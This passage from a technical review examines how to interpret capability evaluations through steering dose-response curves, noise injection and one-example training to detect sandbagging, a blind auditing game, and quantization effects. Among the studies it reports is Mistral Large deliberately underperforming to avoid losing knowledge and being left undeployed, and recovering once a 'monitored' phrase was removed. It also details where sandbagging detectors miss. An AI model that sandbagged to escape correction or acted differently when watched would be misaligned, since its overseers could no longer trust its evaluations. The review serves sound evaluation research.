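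Apparent damage can also show up at one strength and disappear at a higher one. With Yap's tool-use vector, the share of scenarios without any tool call rose from 38% to 58% at strength 2, then fell to 26% at strength 3, where the agent made about three times as many calls as it did unsteered. Someone who had stopped at strength 2 would probably have concluded that the vector had damaged the agent. However, this pattern is based on only a few strengths, and Yap treats the absence of tool calls as a sign of incoherence, although an agent can sometimes answer sensibly without tools.

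Flat curves are ambiguous because small interventions can have little effect on a model. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer and measured the resulting change near the end of the model. Small rotations had almost no effect, but the effect grew rapidly as the rotations got larger. The flat part of the curve, which they call an activation plateau, may come from a mechanism that corrects errors or from a more general robustness to changes in the activations. The most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive, so a strength that is more than enough for one vector may have almost no effect with another.

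An edit can also be strong enough but in the wrong place. When Yap applied the autonomy vector only while the agent was writing, and not while it read the prompt, other tool calls rose by 0.13 standard deviations at strength 1 and 0.02 at strength 2. Applying the vector throughout raised them by 1.01 at strength 2. Yap describes the writing-only effect as zero, but with 50 scenarios per condition, a rough 95% interval at strength 2 runs from −0.4 to 0.4. A modest effect is therefore still possible, though not one as large as the effect of applying the vector throughout.

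An abrupt change in behaviour as the intervention gets stronger may be a switch between two coherent behaviours rather than a breakdown. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved a model's activations from those for one prompt to those for another. The output barely changed for most of the way, then shifted abruptly. The regions on either side of the shift seem to correspond to differences in meaning, and their boundaries are sharper in larger models and later in training.

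*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple account of why behaviour can switch abruptly as steering gets stronger. Within a moderate range, each unit of steering adds a constant amount to the log-odds of a behaviour. If the log-odds start at −4 and rise by 2 per unit, the probabilities at strengths 0 to 4 are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Most of the change happens between strengths 1 and 3, although the log-odds rise steadily. The paper's model predicted held-out probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B closely (a correlation of 0.98), but the linear relationship did not hold at very large strengths.

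Examples in the prompt also add to the log-odds, so they change the strength at which the cliff occurs. A target task and a control task with different prompts may therefore change at different strengths even if the intervention isn't specific to either. If coherence stays high on both sides of the cliff, a switch is more likely than a collapse.

Fitting a smooth curve through a collapse in coherence can give a misleading half-effect point. In one of Pinto's tests on OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response was 0.995 at strength 30 and −0.005 at strength 43, while the share of coherent outputs fell from 23% to 1%. The fitted curve put the half-effect point at 37, which was 20 units above the figure for chat, but the observed responses crossed the halfway level about 4 units below the chat figure. Pinto excluded this case. It is safer to mark the strengths at which coherence collapses before fitting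 a curve.

### Why strong pushes cause damage

*Why Steering Works* turns its account of steering damage, in which strong pushes move activations out of the region that later layers can use, into an equation. The activation's remaining validity, or how well those layers can still use it, at strength m is

D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)²/L]^(−p).

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the region, L sets how far the activation can move before validity drops, and p sets how steeply validity then falls. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three.

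The study applies this function to two quantities. Preference is the log-odds of an answer that expresses the concept against a matched answer that expresses its opposite. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two answers instead of something else, such as nonsense. The equations are

preference = (am + c)D(m) + b and utility = c′D(m) + b′,

where a measures how well the push aligns with the concept and the other letters are constants. Steering therefore changes preference both directly, through am, and through the loss of validity, but changes utility only through the loss of validity.

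Suppose m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, a = 1 and c = b = 0. At strengths 1, 2 and 4, validity is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Preference rises and then falls even though nothing in this model suppresses the concept. A peak in the target score is therefore weak evidence of a suppressor unless control-task performance and coherence are still intact at the peak.

The curves fitted the measurements with R² above 0.95 in most settings across two models. However, each preference curve has up to nine adjustable constants, and the equation can fit several different shapes. At high strengths, the term amD(m) keeps rising if p is below 0.5, levels off if p is exactly 0.5 and shrinks towards zero if p is higher. A good fit therefore doesn't establish that leaving a region caused the damage.

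Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, start from a simplified model instead of a fitted curve. In their model, each concept is a separate set of tokens, each context contains only one concept, and training has reproduced the data's probabilities perfectly. They prove three results about steering towards a concept:

- **Individual tokens.** Most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as the strength increases. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens within it, and a few tokens keep rising or falling throughout.
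- **The concept as a whole.** Its total probability follows an S-shaped curve.
- **Prediction error.** Near zero, cross-entropy (the average of −ln of the probability given to the correct next token) rises with the square of the strength. A perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, so moving a little in either direction costs almost nothing at first.

The first result suggests another way an intervention can seem to recover an ability without doing so. The probability of "hydrogen" could rise and then fall under a vector for an unrelated concept, because the probabilities of most tokens do. A score based on one answer token is more vulnerable to this than a score for explanations that a judge checks.

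They also prove that at very large strengths, an ordinary transformer's output no longer depends on the prompt. The steered residual stream is h + αv + R(α), where R(α) collects the later layers' responses to the addition of αv. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so R(α) stays bounded while αv keeps growing, and the final rescaling leaves only the direction of v. An experimenter can check for this by asking unrelated questions. If a question about zinc and one about the capital of France get nearly the same reply, the failure on the zinc question is not evidence about the model's knowledge of chemistry.

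In tests on eleven models, cross-entropy had the predicted U shape at strengths near zero and levelled off at large strengths. A damage measure may therefore stop rising only because there is little left to damage. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely next token.

### Direction and length do different things

Adding a concept's vector to an activation turns the activation towards that concept and usually changes its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated these effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained classifiers to detect each concept from activations. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the whole activation,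 while those given only its length performed near chance.

In one experiment, researchers rotated every activation until its cosine with the steering vector reached a chosen value, and varied its length separately. At a cosine of 0.7, increasing the length by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the intended behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Two edits can therefore give an activation exactly the same direction and have similar effects on the intended behaviour, but differ greatly in how much they damage the model. Some steering methods keep the original length to protect the model, but here that did more damage than increasing it.

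Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves less room for everything else the activation represents. This fits the geometry. If an activation starts perpendicular to the steering vector, turning it to a cosine of 0.7 at fixed length shrinks its original content to 71% of its former size, compared with 86% with the 20% increase in length. But the next layer rescales its input, which removes almost all of this difference. The increase may instead help because later layers' additions change the direction of a longer activation less.

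The experiments covered only one layer per model and length increases of up to 20%, so the best length for other set-ups is unknown. In a dose-response experiment, it helps to record the angle and the activation's length as well as the coefficient. Otherwise two methods may appear to differ in their effect on an ability when they differ only in how they change the activation's length.

### When the steering metric improves and the text does not

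Very strong steering can improve a score while making the text worse. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, measure steering partly by a difference in logits, and report that extreme strengths improve this metric while the text drifts in meaning and loses coherence. They also found that datasets with larger selected strengths did not have higher accuracy, but this doesn't show how increasing the strength would affect accuracy on any one dataset.

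A metric that compares only two answers can improve even when the model almost never gives either one. Suppose an unsteered model gives the desired answer a probability of 20% and the undesired one 60%, a difference in log-probability of −1.1. Under strong steering, these probabilities fall to 0.2% and 0.01%, and nearly all of the remaining probability goes to the word "the". The difference rises to +3.0, which looks like a large improvement. In the terms of *Why Steering Works*, preference has risen while utility has collapsed. Reporting the total probability of the two answers would reveal the problem.

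### A worked example with five doses

This example uses invented numbers for the zinc experiment. The experimenter asks 500 chemistry and 500 history questions at each of five strengths, measured as a fraction of the typical activation length. As a positive control, the experimenter also tests a second vector already known to suppress chemistry answers.

Before the main run, the experimenter decides that a dose is interpretable if it meets three conditions. The positive control must produce a detectable effect, at least 95% of answers must be coherent, and the data must rule out a loss of 10 points or more in history.

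| Strength | Chemistry | History | Coherent answers | Positive control detected | Is a null interpretable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 80% | 80% | 99% | – | – |
| 0.05 | 79% | 80% | 99% | No | No, too weak |
| **0.10** | 62% | 79% | 98% | Yes | **Yes** |
| **0.15** | 45% | 77% | 97% | Yes | **Yes** |
| 0.20 | 38% | 58% | 75% | Yes | No, damage has begun |
| 0.30 | 4% | 6% | 12% | Yes | No, the model is broken |

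At a dose of 0.15, the history score has fallen by 3 points, with a rough 90% interval from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 7, so this dose passes. The chemistry score has fallen by 35 points. If history is a well-matched control, broad damage is a poor explanation of that loss. These curves cannot show whether the chemistry knowledge is gone or merely unexpressed.

At 0.20, a quarter of the answers are incoherent. If all of those had been right instead, the history score would have been 83%, so we can no longer tell from the data how much history knowledge the model has lost. The string of fragments about zinc most likely comes from 0.30, where nearly everything fails.

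Suppose the chemistry score had stayed at 80% at every strength up to 0.15. At 0.10 and 0.15, this null result would be informative, because the experiment can detect suppression at those strengths and the model is still intact. The experimenter could conclude that this vector has little effect on chemistry there. The same score at 0.05 would be uninformative, because even the known suppressor has no visible effect at that strength.

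If no strength had met all three conditions, the experiment could not have produced an interpretable null result. The experimenter would then have needed smaller steps in strength or a less damaging intervention.

### Choosing the strength on separate data

Testing an intervention at several strengths makes a false positive more likely. If a vector has no effect, five independent tests at different strengths, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. Choosing the best score also overstates the effect. With 100 questions and a true score of 50%, the best of five independent scores will average about 56%. Scores from the same questions are usually correlated, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

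Pinto describes earlier work in which a steering method won 71% of comparisons when the researcher used the best strength for each pair, but had an average effect of almost exactly zero at one fixed strength. Different cases may need different strengths, which may explain some of that gap, but the published data don't show how much comes from selection.

An evaluator can also produce a misleading null result by trying many strengths and reporting the one at which harmful behaviour disappears. That strength may have broken the model, or the behaviour may have been absent from that sample by chance.

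The remedy is to choose the range on one set of prompts and measure the result on another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the strength below it that best expresses the concept without losing more than a fixed amount of quality. An experimenter who wants to interpret a null result should do both steps on the tuning prompts, then report the whole curve on the test prompts, along with any difference in the interpretable range.

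### What a dose-response curve can prove

In the worked example, chemistry performance falls steadily as the steering strength increases. Chance would rarely produce such a steady decline, and the experimenter changed only the strength, so the curve is good evidence that steering caused the loss.

Broad damage grows with the strength of the intervention, so even a random vector can produce a smooth decline in chemistry performance. Such a decline is not evidence that the tested vector has a special connection to chemistry. The experimenter therefore also needs curves for the matched control vectors.

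A steering vector can have a distinctive effect at one strength and not at another, so it has to be compared with random vectors across the whole range. Pinto tests at least five random vectors of equal length alongside each steering vector and looks for the strength at which the steering vector's results no longer stand out. Pinto excludes a case from the main conclusions if either of its half-effect points lies above that strength, even when the fitted curve looks smooth.

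## Trying to recover the ability with noise or training

In the zinc experiment, the experimenter can switch off the steering vector to check whether the chemistry knowledge survived. This isn't possible if the change is permanent, or if an evaluator receives a model that fails chemistry questions without an earlier version to compare it with. Instead, the evaluator can make a small change to the model and see whether correct answers appear.

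The noise or training has to contain too little information to teach the model the ability. Random noise contains no chemistry, so a model that starts answering chemistry questions correctly after someone adds noise to its weights probably had the ability already. Training on one solved problem provides a little chemistry but can't teach the whole subject. If neither method brings out correct answers, the evaluator learns much less, because the noise may have missed whatever was holding the answers back, or may have also damaged the model's knowledge of chemistry.

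### How the noise test works

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed this test for sandbagging:

1. Score the unaltered model on a set of questions. This is the baseline, b.
2. Add a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and ask the same questions again.
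3. Do this for every σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with new random numbers each time. The best score is m.
4. Divide m by b to get the improvement ratio.
5. Repeat the sweep with five random seeds and keep the highest ratio.

The full test involves scoring about 500 noised models. Tice and colleagues stopped at a noise level of 0.01 because the models became incoherent above it. They reasoned that noise should rarely help a model that is already performing at full ability. In a sandbagging model, however, noise may disrupt whatever keeps the score down before it destroys the skill.

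They made most of their models underperform with a prompt that told them to answer badly. Two others were password-locked. They also put Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a situation that gave it a reason to score low. The table shows some of the ratios, including the highest and lowest in each column:

| Model | Test | Normal | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 1.074 | 1.178 |
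| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (word problems) | 1.143 | 1.797 |
| Phi-3-medium | AI2 (school science) | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | 1.026 | 1.564 |
| Deepseek-7B, password-locked | GSM8K | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral-7B, password-locked | WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large | GSM8K | 1.075 | 1.515 |

Every sandbagging ratio was higher than every normal ratio, but the highest normal ratio, 1.143 (standard error 0.08), was close to the lowest sandbagging ratio, 1.178. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was 96.2% accurate on models left out of its training.

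The Mistral Large case is the most realistic. The prompt asked the model to do its best, but the model then read in a developer's note that if it scored above 5% in arithmetic, the developers would remove its knowledge of the subject and not deploy it. Without noise, it solved about two thirds of 30 word problems. Two versions with added noise solved all 30.

Luck is a poor explanation for the perfect scores. If each problem had an independent two-thirds chance of a correct answer, a perfect score would occur about five times in a million attempts, so 500 attempts would probably not produce one. The written reasoning also changed. Before noise was added, it gave the threshold as the reason for some wrong answers, but in the two perfect versions it didn't mention the incentive.

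The comparison with the normal ratio of 1.075 is less impressive than it looks. That figure comes from a version of the note that threatened the model with more training if it scored badly. A rise from 93% to 100% would give the same ratio, and a model that starts at 93% cannot get a higher one, however it responds to noise. Changing the prompt would also have been an easier way to find the hidden ability. When Tice and colleagues deleted a phrase saying that the answers were being monitored, Mistral Large returned to full performance without any noise.

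### What can inflate the ratio

The ratio compares the best of hundreds of scores with a baseline, so it has the same selection bias as choosing the best of several steering strengths. For a model with a true score of 50% on 100 questions, the best of 500 independent scores would average about 65%, a ratio of 1.3. The real inflation is usually smaller, partly because strong noise damages the model.

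Selection can't supply knowledge of a whole subject, though, because picking one model out of 500 conveys at most 9 bits of information about the test, while the answer key to 100 four-option questions contains 200 bits.

Tice and colleagues also tried up to 100 seeds at the most effective noise size, and the best score kept rising. This is weak evidence of further recovery, since adding seeds can't lower the best score. Retesting the best models on new questions is a better check. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, did this with 300 noised versions of each of 18 ordinary models. For each model, they kept the 20 versions that scored best on GSM8K and tested them on new problems. On average, only a fifth of the 20 still beat the original model.

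A low baseline inflates the ratio too. A gain of 10 percentage points gives a ratio of 3 if the model starts at 5%, but only 1.125 if it starts at 80%. Sandbagging models start low and normal ones tend to start high, so the ratio would partly separate them even if noise raised both by the same number of points. A fairer comparison would use a normal model that is weak at the task and starts from the same score. The evaluator should also report the raw scores, and perhaps the odds ratio, which is less sensitive to the starting point (3.4 and 2.25 in these examples).

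Multiple-choice tests add another problem. A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly can score close to zero on four-option questions. If noise makes it stop following the instruction and guess, its score rises to 25%. This rise shows that the noise disrupted whatever suppressed the right answers, but not that the model can still use its knowledge. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.286 could come from a rise from 7% to 72%, which would be convincing, or from 2% to 21%, which is still below chance.

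The noised model has to score clearly above chance to show that a skill has returned. On 100 four-option questions, 33 correct answers would be enough at the 5% level for a model chosen in advance. If the evaluator picks the best of 500 noised models, they should require about 43.

A score far below chance suggests that a model is withholding an ability, even before anyone adds noise. Someone who guesses gets 7 or fewer out of 100 right about three times in a million, so a model that scores this low must recognise many of the right answers in order to avoid them, unless it keeps choosing a position, such as the last option, that is rarely correct. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out that none of the five detection approaches it reviews examines answer positions. Shuffling the options and repeating the test would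 reveal such a habit.

Guessing doesn't explain all of the results in the noise study. In one experiment, Tice and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to get at most x% of its answers right and changed only x. Noise improved its score by more than 10% at every x they tried below 70. Switching to guessing would lower the score of a model already well above 25%. GSM8K answers are also numbers, so guessing rarely succeeds there. However, the GSM8K ratios are less precise, and the ratio of 5.000 for the password-locked Deepseek model has a standard error of 1.67.

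### Ordinary models can improve too

Tice and colleagues argue that a large rise is distinctive enough to reveal sandbagging without a normal model for comparison. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, give a reason to doubt this. They added random noise to ordinary models thousands of times, kept the 50 versions that scored best on training questions, and combined their answers to new questions by vote. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 86.7% on GSM8K with this method.

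Gan and Isola then compared these answers with the original model's. On 19.0% of the problems, the original had the right number but in a format that the scoring program rejected. On another 12.3%, the original got the number wrong and the noised versions got it right. The original was right and the noised versions wrong on only 0.7%. These figures imply that the original scored about 56%, so the improvement ratio is about 1.55, slightly above Mistral Large's. Voting accounts for some of the improvement, because a single noised model improved much less than 50 voting together.

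Gan and Isola don't think these models were also sandbagging, mainly because the method substantially improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B too. That model's training data and methods are public, so they could check that nobody had deliberately trained it to underperform.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if a rise in score under noise means only that the model had been scoring below its capacity. For example, a model that solves a problem but puts the answer in the wrong place has an ability its score doesn't reflect, though nothing is suppressing it. Such rises may also be more common in larger models. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that improved performance grew with model size.

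*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and instead adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token, keeping those numbers fixed while the model writes. This recovers the gains from weight noise and sometimes exceeds them. The study shows that the gains don't require useful structure in the weights near the original ones, though it doesn't rule out that such structure exists.

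An evaluator could use the same method as a control. If a random bias on the output raises the score as much as weight noise does, the noise may only have made the model favour certain words or answer letters, so the rise is not evidence that the noise broke something inside the model.

### A blind test

In the studies so far, the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. The investigators in the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025 didn't know, which made their task harder. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, hid abilities, and the other three (Baobab, Maple and Yew) did not, although some had harmless odd habits. The investigators spent up to 160 person-hours examining the models without training them, then up to 80 more with training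 allowed.

A sandbagging model needed a 10-point gain from its password, and that gain also had to be statistically significant with 100 questions. The test counts only questions where the password changes whether the answer is right. A 10-point gain passes if the password corrects 15 wrong answers and makes 5 right answers wrong (p = 0.04), but just fails if those numbers are 16 and 6 (p = 0.052).

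The investigators classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three normal models was sandbagging, but thought there was only a 25% chance that Cedar was. With training, they correctly identified Cedar and became less suspicious of Maple, but stopped suspecting Oak, which they had caught before. They now had two of the five right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, since two correct out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

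The investigators didn't try noise during the game. Taylor and colleagues tested it afterwards, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was performing well. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but both averages fall within the range that Tice and colleagues found for normal models. An evaluator relying on that range would have missed most of the sandbagging.

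This is partly because some of the hidden gains were small. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Cedar scored 75% without its password and 90% with it, so a ratio of 1.2 would have meant full recovery. Noise raised the ratio on these tasks to about 1.25. But on Intercode CTF, a set of computer-security puzzles that the model solves with tools, the password raised Cedar's score from 31% to 58%, so full recovery would have given a ratio of almost 1.9.

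Taylor and colleagues got ratios of about 2 from models they had only prompted to underperform, so noise may disrupt an instruction more easily than a trained behavior. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two password-locked models in the earlier study had ratios above 3.

They also compared each ratio with how far the model scored below the model it was made from. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.74), and the trend was similar with and without the password. Noise therefore seems to detect underperformance in general, whether or not anyone intended it.

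### Training on one correct answer

Training recovered much more. For each task, the investigators looked for a question that Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, answered correctly and the suspect model consistently got wrong. They trained the suspect on that one solution, up to 64 times over, and tested it at several stages. The results below, some of which come from after the game, are the best scores:

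| Model | Task | Before | After training | With password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagging) | BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar (sandbagging) | Intercode CTF | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Cedar (sandbagging) | GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Oak (sandbagging) | Intercode CTF | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab (normal) | GPQA Diamond | 55% | 65% | – |
| Baobab (normal) | Tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | – |
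| Maple (normal) | BIG-Bench Hard | 91% | 91% | – |
| Maple (normal) | Tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | – |

Training on one demonstration raised both sandbagging models at least to the scores they reached with the password, on every task where they had underperformed. The investigators would probably have caught Oak with enough time to train it on Intercode CTF. But normal models sometimes improved too. Baobab, a normal model, gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, which kept the investigators convinced that it was sandbagging.

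The size of the rise is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak gained 36 points on Intercode CTF, but only 13 with its password. Before the team turned it into Oak, the original model scored 56%, so some of the extra gain may have reversed damage from that process. The rest could come from ordinary improvement or from keeping the best of several test scores.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous can train it and use the higher score, but one who wants to know whether the model was sandbagging still has to explain why the score rose.

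### Telling recovery from new learning

An evaluator can't tell from the type of training alone whether a model has recovered an old ability or learned a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviours it would not have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, may only make existing behaviours more frequent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines teaching and elicitation, and develops these definitions through proofs and toy models. In practice, an evaluator can look at how much the model could have learned from the training data, how much a comparison model gains, and whether the gain extends to other tasks.

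Fewer examples leave less room for new learning, but the number of examples matters less than how many of the test answers they give away. One solved science problem can't contain the answers to a whole exam, so Cedar must already have had most of what it needed for its 17-point gain on GPQA Diamond. In the tic-tac-toe test, however, the opponent always responds in the same way, so a model can win every game by copying the moves in a single demonstration. Baobab's rise from 28% to 98% is therefore little evidence that it could already play well.

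The evaluator can also give the same training to a model that isn't hiding anything and compare the gains. On BIG-Bench Hard, Cedar gained 17 points. The team had made Cedar from the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which gained 2 points from similar training, so about 15 points of Cedar's gain look like recovery. The investigators could compare Cedar only with a smaller Llama model, which gained 10 points. That comparison would have reduced the estimate to 7 points, but the smaller model started at 61% and had more room to improve. Outside evaluators will often have this problem, because they seldom have a trustworthy model with similar abilities.

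A gain that spreads to unrelated tasks is harder to explain as new learning. After training on one GPQA Diamond solution, Cedar improved by 17 points on Intercode CTF and 41 on tic-tac-toe. A science problem doesn't teach a model to solve security puzzles or play tic-tac-toe, so the training probably switched off a general habit of underperforming. But models that aren't sandbagging can show transfer too. Training the smaller Llama model on a programming task improved its score on BIG-Bench Hard as much as training on BIG-Bench Hard itself. A sandbagging model may also show no transfer. Oak underperformed only on Intercode CTF, and training it on BIG-Bench Hard raised its score on that benchmark by 7 points but didn't improve its Intercode CTF score.

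Gröger and colleagues suggest limiting what the training can change. They learn one vector for each layer and add it to that layer's activations for every input. Because the vectors are the same for every question, any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the original model. They count the ability as one the model already had if the vectors improve answers to questions outside the training set. If only the answers to training questions improve, they call it memorised.

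Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the constant push raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common training method that adds small adjustable matrices to the weights, reached 74.5%. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, LoRA required training 9.2 million numbers, while the constant push required only about 40,000.

The best evidence for the test comes from early versions of OLMo-2-7B, saved during its original training. Gröger and colleagues tried to make these versions answer in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of training, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 scripts and the constant push with only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the push succeeded with 38 to 41. The push apparently worked only once the model had acquired the ability, while LoRA could teach it earlier.

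New learning can still look like recovery in this test. Gröger and colleagues also trained models on a letter cipher and a table of words with arbitrary answers, which no model could have known in advance. The models learned both just as well with the constant push as with LoRA. A few tens of thousands of numbers can store a short table, and a model that has the table can apply it to new inputs. In the zinc case, the evaluator should therefore test reactions whose answers don't follow from the training questions, as well as new wordings of the same facts.

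### When nothing brings the ability back

A failed attempt is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the method recovers hidden abilities more often. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be hiding an ability or to lack it, and the method gives a false recovery in 2% of models that lack it. If the method recovers 80% of hidden abilities, a success raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 98%, and a failure lowers it to 17%. If the method recovers only 17% of hidden abilities, a success still raises the probability to 89%, but a failure lowers it only to 46%.

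Weight noise may often be closer to the second case. Gröger and colleagues used noise to search for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, that they could produce with a trained constant push. For each, they measured how far they could alter the push before it lost half its effect. Noise never found the behaviour in the quarter of cases where the push tolerated the least change, and succeeded only 17% of the time in the quarter where the push tolerated the most. Two of the nine behaviours were the cipher and the word table, which the models did not know beforehand, so some of these failures were the correct result. Tice and colleagues expect noise to work less well on harder tasks, because it may destroy a fragile skill before it disrupts the sandbagging.

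Training can fail too. In the auditing game, the investigators trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had brought out hidden abilities in earlier studies. Cedar and Oak did not improve, and their scores on most tasks fell. Someone without the passwords might have taken this as evidence that the models had no hidden abilities. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) tries to find the mechanism behind the underperformance, which could eventually make recovery more reliable.

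As a positive control for the zinc case, the evaluator could password-lock the chemistry ability of a similar model and try the same noise and training on it. If these methods recover the locked ability but not the suspect one, it becomes more plausible that the suspect model lacks the ability, though withholding that arose naturally may be harder to undo than a password lock. Taylor and colleagues had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability. They required each normal model in the game to stay within 5 percentage points of its original score because a larger drop might have been hidden underperformance.

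## Compressed, unlearned and attacked models

A model that nobody has steered can still fail the zinc question. It may be a compressed copy, a version its developer trained to forget hazardous chemistry, or the target of an attack through its input. A wrong answer can be misleading in each case, though for different reasons.

### Rounding the weights

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give a simple rule for quantizing a block of weights to N bits. The gap between neighbouring values is

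Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / (2^(N−1) − 1),

and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of Δ. For a block with the weights 0.70, 0.34, −0.12 and 0.04, the results are:

| Bits | Gap | 0.70 | 0.34 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0055 | 0.700 | 0.342 | −0.121 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.7 | 0.233 | −0.233 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

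The weights barely move at 8 bits, but three of the four become zero at 2 bits.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured how much performance survives. They subtracted the score expected from guessing, so 100% means no loss and 0% means that the model does no better than chance. These are their averages for three sizes of Qwen3:

| Bits | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
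|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

A 2-bit copy's failure on the zinc question is almost no evidence about chemistry in particular, because the copy fails at nearly everything. At 3 bits, the loss depends on the task. The 8-billion-parameter model kept 90% of its performance on commonsense questions but only 77% on knowledge questions. An experimenter who used commonsense questions as the control task could mistake this ordinary difference for a specific loss of chemistry. The loss at 3 bits also depends on the rounding method. The same model kept 38% of its performance under simple rounding and 91% under the best of four methods.

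### Changed answers behind an unchanged score

Even when the average score stays the same, many individual answers may have changed. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, give the example of a model that scores 75% both before and after quantization. Out of 100 questions, the answers might break down like this:

| | Right after rounding | Wrong after rounding |
|---|---|---|
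| **Right before** | 60 | 15 |
| **Wrong before** | 15 | 10 |

A compressed model can keep the same score even though some of its answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call these switches flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, they found that accuracy changed by at most about 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

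Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. In Llama2-70b, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

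Suppose a model with these rates starts with 650 of 1,000 questions right. About 33 right answers become wrong, and 46 wrong answers change. If 18 of those 46 become right, slightly more than the third expected by chance, the score falls by only 1.5 points even though 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

A flip on the zinc question is therefore weak evidence of lost knowledge, because the model may have been almost undecided to begin with. The original model's probabilities for the options would show whether it was. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tests whether this kind of instability, measured as disagreement between two quantized copies, is a sign that a particular answer is wrong.

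A high flip rate can also come from guessing. On WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, Rababah and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B scored 52% in its original form and when quantized to 6 bits, but the two versions were both right on only 29% of questions. Two models guessing independently with that accuracy would both be right on 27%. Vicuna had little ability on this test that quantization could have damaged.

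Some of their other differences may not come from quantization. On a science test, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.1% to 62.8% at 8 bits and only slightly further, to 62.0%, at 4 bits, while Vicuna rose from 59.4% to 69.9% at 8 bits. Since 8-bit rounding usually changes scores very little, a difference in how the researchers ran or scored the original models seems more likely.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used 8-bit copies of three small models to measure how many answers change when a model has not changed in any important way. A judge labelled whether each reply complied with a harmful request. Kaya ran two of the models twice without any change, and the text was identical every time. The 8-bit copies gave almost the same probabilities to a reference text as the originals did, but only 7–35% of their replies matched the originals'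 exactly, and the judge's label changed on 3–10% of prompts. Overall compliance rates moved by at most 1.2 points, which is compatible with no change.

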